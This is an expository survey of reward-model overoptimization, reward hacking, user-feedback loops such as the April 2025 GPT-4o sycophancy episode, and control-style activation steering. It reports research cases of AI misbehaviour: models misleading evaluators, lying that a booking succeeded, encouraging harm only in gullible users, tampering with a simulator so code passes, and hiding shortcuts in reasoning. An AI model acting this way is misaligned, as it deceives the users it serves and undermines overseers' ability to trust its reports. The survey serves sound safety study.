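The KL penalty made training settle earlier, but it did not change the gold reward at any given divergence, so a developer could have achieved as much by stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. They also found no simple law for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues later filled this gap with their bound on data and divergence.

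### Methods without a separate reward model

Quality still declines with DPO and its relatives, even though they have no separate proxy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the human-written one in the dataset.

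For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Models with a weak penalty peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO, which trains the model toward a fixed margin between the two responses. In these methods the same network is both the language model and the implicit reward model, so the benefit of size may be the same one that Gao and colleagues found for larger proxy reward models.

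The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. The best-of-N formula, a quadratic in d, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The newer results therefore confirm that quality rises and then falls, but they don't settle the exact shape of the curve.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the training objective constrains the model. The DPO loss depends only on how much more likely the preferred response has become relative to the rejected one. A model can reduce the loss by making both responses less likely, provided the rejected one falls further, and the lost probability has to go to responses that nobody compared. Some of this shift is harmless, since the summaries improved at first while the preferred responses became less likely, and quality fell only past a certain point.

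Ordinary training statistics didn't predict that point. Among models of the same size, neither training loss nor accuracy on preference data was clearly related to the win rate. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long answers.

### Retraining the reward model between rounds

If the proxy fails because the language model has moved away from the responses the proxy was trained on, developers can collect new comparisons and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a and c stay the same and the model covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, the final gold reward is c·d·ln k higher than with a single round. The second round then adds as much as the third and fourth combined.

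In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a language model with 410 million and proxies with 70 million. In each of four rounds, they had the gold model compare responses to 1,000 prompts, trained a new proxy on its choices, and trained the language model for 6,000 steps. They repeated most designs with eight random seeds.

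In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the divergence passed about 200 nats. When the researchers restarted each round from the original language model, the fourth-round scores stayed positive even at high divergence. Gains were small after the third round, and slight overoptimization remained after the fourth with every design.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Part of the benefit probably comes from having more data, because the first proxy learned from about 1,000 comparisons, fewer than the threshold in the 2022 experiments. But proxies that learned only from the newest 1,000 comparisons also prevented the collapse. Fresh comparisons seem to help because they cover the kinds of response that the optimized model writes.

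Runs that continued from the previous round's language model did worst. After overoptimizing a second time, these models had average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with new proxies. Their responses had also become less varied, which left less for further training to select from. The 2022 formula assumes constant coefficients for this kind of run, in which distance accumulates from round to round, and that assumption now looks doubtful. The result also weakens Millidge's claim that feedback makes the starting point matter much less. Going back to an earlier version restored quality after severe overoptimization, but new ratings did not. Wolf and colleagues had some success starting each round partway between the previous round's first and last models, though this did not restore quality in the worst runs either.

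### Why some curves fall and others don't

In the earlier Gaussian example, quality levels off at the raters' own error. In general, whether quality levels off or falls depends on how large the proxy's errors can get and which responses have them.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. They call the error *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Incomes and financial returns often behave like this, while a normal distribution is light-tailed. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn as much proxy reward as it likes while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model:

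1. Choose a very high error t, which the starting model's responses exceed with a tiny probability q.
2. Raise that probability to m/t and scale down all other responses slightly. Since a share m/t of responses now earns more than t, the average proxy reward rises by at least about m.
3. The divergence is roughly (m/t) · ln(m/(t·q)), because only a small share of responses has changed.
4. With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t. Choosing a larger t therefore makes the divergence shrink towards zero, while the gain in proxy reward remains.

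For example, suppose errors exceed t with probability 1/t³. A model could gain at least 10 points of proxy reward by producing responses with errors above 1,000 1% of the time, which requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original model. It could also gain at least 10 points by producing one response in 100,000 with an error above a million, which requires only 0.0003 nats. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, the first option would require about 5,000 nats.

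Nearly all the model's responses are unchanged, so true quality stays about where it started, provided quality itself is light-tailed. A KL penalty does not prevent this, because there is hardly any divergence to penalize. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing, which is milder than the falls below zero in the experiments. Training need not find this solution, since other models also earn very high proxy reward. For light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite result, that true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens, if quality itself has no upper limit.

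They then examined two public reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses written by a Llama model looked roughly normal, and so did most scores for random text. A search for text with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best example in 1% of responses would have increased the KL divergence by 13 nats and raised the average reward by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

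If reward models do have light tails, the declines need another explanation, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality. The proxy need not overrate bad responses on average for this to matter. In an example based on one of theirs, true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy scores all responses exactly except those within one standard deviation of the average. To these ordinary responses it adds random errors with a standard deviation of two. Responses that score above 1 then have an average quality of 0.74, but those that score above 4 average only 0.32, because almost all of them are ordinary responses with lucky errors. Still stricter selection brings the average back towards 1. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but the most extreme scores favour responses at the top of the noisy range.)

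The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests why high-scoring responses might be low in quality. A reward model reduces many aspects of a response to one number, so a valid proof and a convincing fabrication can earn the same score. Fabrication is usually easier, so optimization drifts towards it.

### From decline to catastrophe

A negative score on these curves means that the model has become worse, which could range from writing clumsy summaries to causing real harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when optimizing an imperfect reward leads to disaster. It covers rewards that depend only on outcomes, regardless of the actions the agent takes to reach them.

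Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two levels. The higher level is that of a robot controlled by an untrained network, which has no information about the world or what people want and will probably fall over and lie there. The lower level is that of an extremely capable robot pursuing an arbitrary goal, which could rearrange the world until little that people value was left. In one of their examples, a coding agent for an electricity grid earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

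Designers can forbid any particular trick once they have thought of it. The main theorem concerns how much information they would need to supply in advance. In the simplest case, possible outcomes belong to L groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The designers don't know which one when they write the reward. The agent does know, and it picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. A safe proxy must therefore point to a good outcome in nearly every group, which requires

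information ≥ L · [ v·log₂(v/u) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u)) ] bits

Here u is the share of outcomes that are safe, and v is how often the agent's choice must be safe. If u is 1% and v is 50%, each group requires 2.3 bits. A million groups would require 2.3 million bits, and therefore at least 2.3 million comparisons, because each comparison provides at most one bit. Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be far higher, since describing one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes.

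The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But human values for different outcomes are related, and a reward model that learns to penalize tampering with one simulator may recognize tampering with another. A second theorem allows for this by letting the proxy generalize perfectly within classes of similar outcomes. Its bound replaces the number of groups with one divided by the attainability of the most attainable class. Marklund and colleagues argue that this factor remains huge if all the outcomes in a class are attainable in the same circumstances. But if even one broad class is almost always attainable, such as leaving the grid's safety limits alone, the bound drops to a few bits. It would then not establish whether a safe reward is hard or easy to specify.

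Weaker optimization can still help. Under a KL penalty of the same form as in RLHF, Marklund and colleagues prove that for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy and a correction strength that together improve on the uninformed starting point. They call this Goldilocks' law. It does not provide a way to find this combination or guarantee a minimum improvement.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, changes the two reference levels. The upper one is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. The lower one is the value of a course of events that is unrelated to human preferences and lacks the benefits of past human effort. Performance is more catastrophic the closer it is to the lower level, so a robot that breaks a vase does harm but falls only slightly below the upper level. None of the gold-model experiments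 measures anything on this scale.

### Pessimistic rewards and ensembles

Even if quality falls under ordinary optimization, it may not fall under every method. Several researchers design the optimizer to discount high scores that rest on little evidence.

One approach trains several proxies and gives each response the lowest of their scores. A response that one proxy overrates by accident then gains nothing unless all the others overrate it too. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that this kind of cautious scoring reduces overoptimization, even when a quarter of the labels are noise. In the repeated rounds run by Wolf and colleagues, averaging the 70-million-parameter proxies from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one. By the fourth round, both the average and the lowest score of 160-million-parameter proxies gave results close to those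 from pooling all the data. Like a panel of AI judges, an ensemble cannot correct a bias that all its members share.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply pessimism when selecting among responses. An example shows the problem they address. Suppose 89% of responses have a true quality of 0.5 and 10% have a quality of 0.8, all correctly scored, while the remaining 1% are worthless but receive a score of 1. Average quality is 0.53 without selection and 0.63 when the highest-scored of 10 responses is chosen. A set of 100 responses usually includes a worthless one, which is then chosen for its high score, so average quality drops to 0.29. With 500 responses, it is almost zero.

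Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, also draws many responses, but it limits how much selection can raise the probability of any one of them. Above a cut-off, a response's chance of selection grows in proportion to its score, so the algorithm doesn't always choose the top scorer. The developer sets the limit separately from N, so drawing more responses doesn't loosen it. Huang and colleagues prove that performance does not degrade as N grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell with more draws, while the new method avoided the fall. In several tests it also reached a higher peak. In theory, best-of-N can match it if the developer knows the ideal N and the starting model satisfies stricter conditions.

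Pessimism does not remove the cost of a bad proxy. Let ε² be the proxy's average squared error on the starting model's responses, and let C measure how rare the desired responses are, so that C = 100 for a response the starting model gives 1% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case every selection method falls short of the desired responses by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

In the example, ε² is 0.01, because 1% of responses have an error of 1. The shortfall for responses that rare can therefore be at least 0.25. A low average error can still allow a large shortfall if the errors are concentrated on the few responses that selection favours.

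### Training for the worst plausible reward

*Distributionally robust* training optimizes a policy for the worst of the rewards that could plausibly be true given the proxy. This can be too cautious. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) propose minimizing the worst-case *regret* instead, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy under the same plausible reward.

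Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with proxy scores of 1 and 0, and the true scores could differ from these by up to 1.5 points in total. To maximize its worst-case reward, a model should ignore the proxy scores and give each response half the time, whereas to minimize its worst-case regret, it should give the higher-scoring response 83% of the time. If the possible error were at most one point, minimizing regret would mean always giving the higher-scoring response. As the possible error grows beyond that, the regret-minimizing choice approaches an even split.

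In their experiment, regret-based training reached the highest peak in gold reward on new prompts.

| Training method | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| Robust regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Standard robust training | 0.79 |

The improvement over GRPO is about 13%, while the standard robust method did worse than using the proxy without correction. Both comparisons use peak results, so they don't show how much quality each method would lose by training too long.

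The guarantee also depends on how large the plausible errors are, which the developer has to choose. Wang and colleagues limit the sum of the errors over all responses to a prompt, which suits a proxy that badly misjudges a few responses. But a preference for flattery adds a little to the score of every flattering response, and there are so many possible responses that the total could far exceed any limit a developer would set.

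### What a gold model leaves out

In most gold-model experiments, the labels are right by definition, and the proxy makes errors because it is small or was trained on too little data. Gao and colleagues name a second source of overoptimization, a mismatch between the labels and what people intend, which their design cannot capture. Raters may choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted.

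A gold model that learned from human ratings may also have learned the raters' biases. If it scores agreement with the user half a point too high, a language model that becomes more sycophantic earns a higher gold score even as its advice gets worse. Better proxies, larger datasets and repeated rounds would all make the language model follow the gold model more closely, including its biases. The experiments can therefore show that a proxy's own errors cause a decline, but a gold score that levels off or keeps rising is weak evidence that real quality does the same.

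The similarity between the gold and proxy models is another problem. Researchers make the gold model much larger than the proxy to imitate human preferences that no proxy can capture fully. But both are language models with similar training, and Gao and colleagues caution that correlations between reward models could keep the results from transferring to people. As responses become less familiar, a proxy might continue to agree with another model for longer than it would with a person. In that case, real quality would start to fall earlier than the curves suggest.

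Replacing the gold model with ordinary raters would remove the second difficulty but not the first. Measuring a decline that raters can't see would require better judgments than theirs, for instance from experts with time to check each answer. A full curve needs a great many of these judgments, and Gao and colleagues used a gold model because even ordinary ratings are expensive to collect.

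## Online fine-tuning: slow feedback and raters the model influences

A gold model scores every response immediately and by a fixed standard. Developers who keep updating a deployed model from its users' reactions have neither advantage. Reactions can arrive after the model has changed, and some effects of an answer appear only long after the user has rated it. The model can also influence its raters by persuading them that a wrong answer is right or by changing what they want.

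### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

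The checks before release missed the problem. Automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gave it to a small group and compared their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

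The company finished the rollout on a Friday and knew by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the faulty version for about five days.

Measurement error explains much of this. The A/B test relied on the same kinds of reaction as the new reward signal, so a bias in those reactions would have made the model look better in both training and the test. The expert testers' assessment was more independent, but OpenAI gave it less weight.

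The gain may also have been too high, since the update gave a biased signal more influence relative to the others. OpenAI has not published the signals' weights or the result of training the same model without thumbs data, so any estimate of how much of the sycophancy came from that data rather than the other changes is conjecture.

Delay prolonged the episode, but neither account suggests that it caused the fault. The model stayed fixed while OpenAI studied the reactions, so late corrections could not accumulate as they do in an unstable loop. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter account, describes a different timing problem. The company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user can approve of advice within seconds and find out months later that it was bad. Neither account shows whether the update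 changed what users wanted.

### What users' reactions measure

Meta ran the kind of comparison that is missing from the GPT-4o episode. Users of its chatbot can mark a response with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions. They then trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, varying only the weight on predicted hearts, and tested each copy on at least a million live prompts.

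| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in users' Love reactions | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Slightly lower helpfulness score, lower safety score |
| 0.3 | +28% | Larger fall in helpfulness, similar fall in safety |

Tripling the weight on hearts almost tripled the increase in hearts, with no sign of levelling off. The models became more positive and bubbly, and under strong optimization they learned to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give hearts when they end a conversation on a warm note, so these lines drew more hearts without making the answers better. The lower helpfulness scores are weaker evidence of exploitation, because putting more weight on hearts also leaves less for the other training goals.

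The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. Hearts also gave some indication of lasting satisfaction. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher among a new user's first-day reactions was associated with 8% higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week. But only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, and Han and colleagues warn that the reward model mainly captures a positive tone.

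Users also express opinions about a response in their next message. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) classified 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. About 82% contained no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Some users complained because the model had rightly refused a dangerous request.

Peng and colleagues used an AI classifier to find and correct 572 such complaints in a training set of about 186,000 examples. Correcting this 0.3% of the labels raised the share of sensitive prompts on which a reward model preferred the refusal, from 28.5% to 90.4% in a standard test. It also lowered the share of harmless prompts on which the reward model preferred a helpful answer to a refusal, from 97% to 72%.

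User feedback was also better than conventional ratings when style was misleading. On a test in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style, the larger of Peng and colleagues' two reward models chose correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional models. Peng and colleagues suggest that people who need a working answer complain when they get a long, wrong one.

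### Raters who approve wrong answers

Raters who try hard to be accurate can still be fooled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages and ten students to judge computer programs. The evaluators had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgments. They judged a model's outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

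For the passages, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgments from this task and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with only a few simple tests. RLHF barely improved the true accuracy of the outputs in any of the three setups, but evaluators approved more of the outputs.

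| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Each passage question had two possible answers, so the evaluators' 58.5% error rate was worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem.

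Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the passage task. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the code cut them to 482 before giving them to the language model. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the language model usually could not work out the right answer. The reward models did not see the passage, so the reward depended on how plausible an argument sounded. In a rerun of the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

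Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer Llama model and made other changes to the training setup. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only the Chatbot Arena setup and did not repeat the human study. They also found that the code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain a model on that task. The original study's first author defended the missing passages by pointing out that human judges in earlier work had not seen the full passages either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other aids.

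The human results still show that people judge a model less accurately after training has rewarded it for persuasion and given it little chance to be correct. They provide much less evidence about ordinary RLHF, where the model can often find the right answer and the reward depends at least partly on correctness. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead exists and that training on user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in production systems.

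### Learning which users to mislead

Deployed models have more information about their raters than Wen and colleagues' models did, because the person who rates the response also wrote the prompt. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, a small Llama model talked to users played by other language models, which gave the conversations a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings and used the updated version in the next round.

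In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and received an error message that the user could not see. It learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users described urges such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage those urges. The starting model had safety training and almost never behaved this way in either task, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

The researchers then let only 2% of the users in the second task reward harmful encouragement. The users' background descriptions hinted at who was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. Honest ratings from the majority could not prevent this because they applied to different prompts. The covariance theorem describes the change on each prompt separately, and harmful answers earned more reward on prompts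 that revealed a vulnerable user.

Adding conventional safety data to the training set did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the examples, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips.

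Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning usually presented harmful advice as good for the user. Google reported in October 2026 that penalizing a model for shortcuts in its written reasoning led it to mention fewer shortcuts but take more without mentioning them.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them easy to exploit. The experiments show that a simple training loop can find such users if they exist, but not how many real users would reward harmful advice or how clearly their messages would identify them. Williams and colleagues cited Wen and colleagues' human study to support the realism of their results, but the later criticism weakens that support.

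### When the model changes what people want

A deceived rater still wants a correct answer. It is harder when the model changes the standard the rater judges by, as if a heater could turn the thermostat's dial. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) represents this by letting the reward depend on the person's *cognitive state* θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action the AI system takes can change both θ and the outside world.

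In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who does not want to see them. The first exposure earns a reward of −100, but it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who gives every later exposure +100. The total is −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three. A system that maximizes the total reward Bob gives at the time of each exposure will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead.

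Using Bob's original preferences throughout avoids this result but creates other problems. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when developers collect the ratings, the system will act to keep him believing them. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Collecting new ratings may not help, because Bob may now sincerely ask for more of the same. Fresh comparisons corrected the proxy in the gold-model experiments because the gold standard did not change.

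A third option is to ask people to judge the whole interaction afterwards, which Carroll and colleagues consider closest to standard RLHF for language models. These judgments don't account for what people thought beforehand, so the system can get better ratings by changing their views, even if it plans only one step ahead.

How far ahead a system plans affects which kinds of influence increase its reward. Carroll and colleagues consider people who can change from one cognitive state to another but not back. They prove that a system that maximizes people's current reactions will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it. Planning only one step ahead isn't safe either, because such a system has no reason to avoid clickbait, which gets clicks now but loses the user's trust later. After the GPT-4o episode,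 OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could expose advice that people come to regret, but it could also reward the system for slowly changing what satisfies them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective allows the system to act only if the person would prefer the result to inaction in every cognitive state they might reach. In Bob's case, no action meets this condition. These results describe what an ideal optimizer would choose and don't establish whether present training methods find such strategies with real people.

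### Beliefs that return through the model

Influence can also spread between users when a model learns from all of them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that models absorb people's beliefs, repeat them with authority and then learn from people who have become more confident. People and models each treat the other's beliefs as independent evidence, so they count the same observations repeatedly.

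Their mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 users, who all try to estimate the same quantity from their own noisy observations. The AI system gives each user's stated belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI system's belief a weight λ₂. A belief that travels from the users to the AI system and back is multiplied by

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂

Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge to the truth if this product is at most 1 and settle on a false value if it is greater. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 if both weights are above 0.1.

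The product works like a loop gain. At 0.9, each repetition of an observation counts less than the last, so the observation never counts more than ten times in the users' combined belief. New observations eventually outweigh the errors in the first few. At 1.1, an observation counts almost 1,300 times after 50 round trips, while a new one counts once, so random errors in the earliest observations determine the final belief. Averaging over more users makes these early errors smaller, but it prevents lock-in only if people give the AI system less weight as the group grows. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI system learns from sources other than people.

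Qiu and colleagues then used GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate 100 people with opinions on topics from an internet debate forum. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority", the same language model with access to all their opinions. On each of four topics, the group moved close to one end of the range of views. This shows that a group can lose its diversity of views through such a loop, but not that it would hold on to an error, because the topics were largely matters of opinion and nobody received new evidence.

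For real-world data, Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages across about 838,000 WildChat conversations. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downwards at each of three switches to a newer version. When they followed the most active users individually, they estimated a decline after updates in all six versions of the analysis, but only two of the estimates were statistically significant.

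The timing fits the hypothesis, but other changes around the same dates could also explain it, and Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. The measure covers the topics people raise with a chatbot. It doesn't measure whether their beliefs became more uniform, more confident or less accurate. The researchers propose randomized experiments, which companies with their own chatbots could run most easily.

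### Training on stale answers

The clearest measurements of delay come from reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. Long answers take time to generate, and waiting for the slowest one leaves expensive computers idle. *Asynchronous* training updates the model while older copies are still generating answers, so the model learns from *stale* answers, which an earlier version produced. *Staleness*, or lag, is the number of updates between that version and the current one.

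In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the lag and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Once every S updates, they refreshed the copy of the model that writes the answers, so the lag rose from zero to S − 1 and then reset. In two small Llama models, the largest learning rate that avoided a collapse was roughly proportional to 1/S.

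The control bound follows almost the same rule, since doubling the delay from ten steps to twenty lowers its cap on the gain from 0.15 to 0.077. But the delayed control loop fails by oscillating around its target, whereas Song and colleagues attribute the collapse to drift in one direction. Stale answers bias each update by at most an amount proportional to Sη. If the bias reinforces the model's recent changes, the model can keep moving the same way until its training objective is no longer reliable. This explanation assumes the drift keeps its direction each time the copy is refreshed, which the bound on the bias does not guarantee. The control formula gives an exact limit, while developers must find the limit for asynchronous training by experiment.

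Lowering the learning rate η does not always prevent collapse. Among runs that collapsed, the number of updates before the collapse was roughly proportional to 1/η, so halving the rate could only double the time until failure. A long period of rising reward therefore does not prove that a run is stable.

Small lags seem to do little harm. In *DORA* (2026), answers that were one update old passed their checks 55.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% for fresh answers. The gap vanished among problems of similar difficulty. It arose because harder problems produce longer answers, which are more likely to be stale when they finish. This comparison measures the quality of the answers, not what the model learns from them. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) finds that allowing a larger lag slows early progress in learning. Part of the lag builds up while an answer is being written and part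 while the finished answer waits to be used.

Larger lags do more harm, but better algorithms can offset much of it. In *GAC* (2026), Qwen3-8B averaged 53.8% on seven reasoning tests after training on fresh answers. With a lag of 16 updates, existing methods for handling stale data scored four to five points lower, while the paper's new method reached 53.7%. At a lag of 32, ordinary GRPO collapsed and the new method remained stable. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) also finds that a version of GRPO designed for delayed data outperforms ordinary GRPO.

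These experiments used tasks such as mathematics, where a correct verdict on an old answer stays correct. But users' complaints can go out of date, and nobody appears to have measured how strongly developers can update a model in response to live reactions before outdated complaints make the feedback loop unstable.

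## Runtime steering: correction during generation

Correcting a deployed model by fine-tuning takes hours or weeks, while runtime steering can change the next word the model generates. Developers can also adjust the steering or switch it off at any time. Most steering methods still depend on human judgment, because they derive their targets from labelled examples.

### From contrasting examples to a steering vector

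To make a model less toxic, a developer can run polite and toxic texts through it and record the activations at one layer. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector:

r = average activation for polite text − average activation for toxic text

During generation, the developer replaces each activation x at that layer with x + α·r, where r is the steering vector and α is the steering coefficient. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two, with averages of (5, 2) for polite text and (1, 2) for toxic text. The steering vector would be the difference, (4, 0), and a coefficient of 0.5 would add 2 to the first number of every activation. A negative coefficient would make the model more toxic.

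The same vector can affect different prompts differently. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that for some behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the prompts. Some vectors also seemed to encode whether the wanted answer was option A or option B, even though the examples were evenly balanced between the two.

### Fixed vectors and closed loops

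A fixed steering vector is open-loop, so it pushes polite and toxic activations equally hard. It uses no sensor during generation, so sensor errors can't affect the output, but any mistakes in the examples used to compute the vector are already part of it.

Closed-loop steering measures the current activation before correcting it. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, scale the steering vector to length one, call it v, and use the product v·x as the reading. Their push is

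u = (target − v·x) · K·v

The matrix K accounts for how later layers will pass the change on. When K has no effect, a target of 6 and a reading of 4 produce a push of 2, and a reading of 6 produces no push. Skifstad and colleagues found that each layer behaves almost linearly near typical activations, which makes standard control methods usable. But the layers differ, so the system isn't time-invariant and Bode's integral doesn't directly apply.

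This method uses the same vector to measure the activation and to push it. A push towards the target therefore always improves the measurement, even if the vector has little to do with the behaviour the developer wants.

### Proportional, integral and derivative steering

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, treat a model's layers as the time steps of a control loop. The error e(k) is the gap between the average activations for wanted and unwanted examples at layer k. If we reduce it to a single number, it obeys

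e(k+1) = a · (e(k) − u(k)) + w

Here u is the push, a is the share of a change that a layer passes on, and w is a disturbance that arises because layers treat examples differently. Suppose two pairs of examples have gaps of 3 and 1, and a layer multiplies the first by 1.2 and the second by 0.8. The average gap becomes 2.2, but the original average gap times the average multiplier is 2. The disturbance is the extra 0.2. Unlike Perrier's toy model, this model has no measurement noise.

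A *proportional* controller makes the push a fixed multiple of the error, u = p·e. Nguyen and colleagues show that several common steering methods fit this description, including fixed vectors, because the vector at each layer is a multiple of the average gap measured there. If the gap settles, e(k+1) equals e(k), and therefore

e = w / (1 − a·(1 − p))

Setting a = 1 and w = 1 gives the thermostat with an accurate thermometer. The gap just before each correction is then 4 at p = 0.25, 2 at p = 0.5 and 1 at p = 1. No stable gain removes the gap unless w is zero.

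An *integral* term adds h times the sum of all earlier gaps to the correction. As with integral action in a thermostat, this leaves no measured gap if the loop settles, but it also causes overshoot. Suppose the gap starts at 10, with p = 0.5 and w = 1. Under proportional control, the gap goes 10, 6, 4, 3 and continues towards 2. With an integral gain of h = 0.2, it goes 10, 6, 2, −1.2, −3.2, −4.0 before turning back, because only negative gaps can reduce the accumulated sum. The gap stays within 0.5 of zero only from layer 15 onwards, so settling takes up a large share of the layers in a model with a few dozen.

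A *derivative* term responds to the latest change in the gap and weakens the push when the gap is closing quickly. In this example, a derivative gain of 0.3 reduces the overshoot only from 4.0 to 3.7. Nguyen and colleagues report that the term substantially reduced overshoot in simulations with a random 150-layer network and a small Qwen model.

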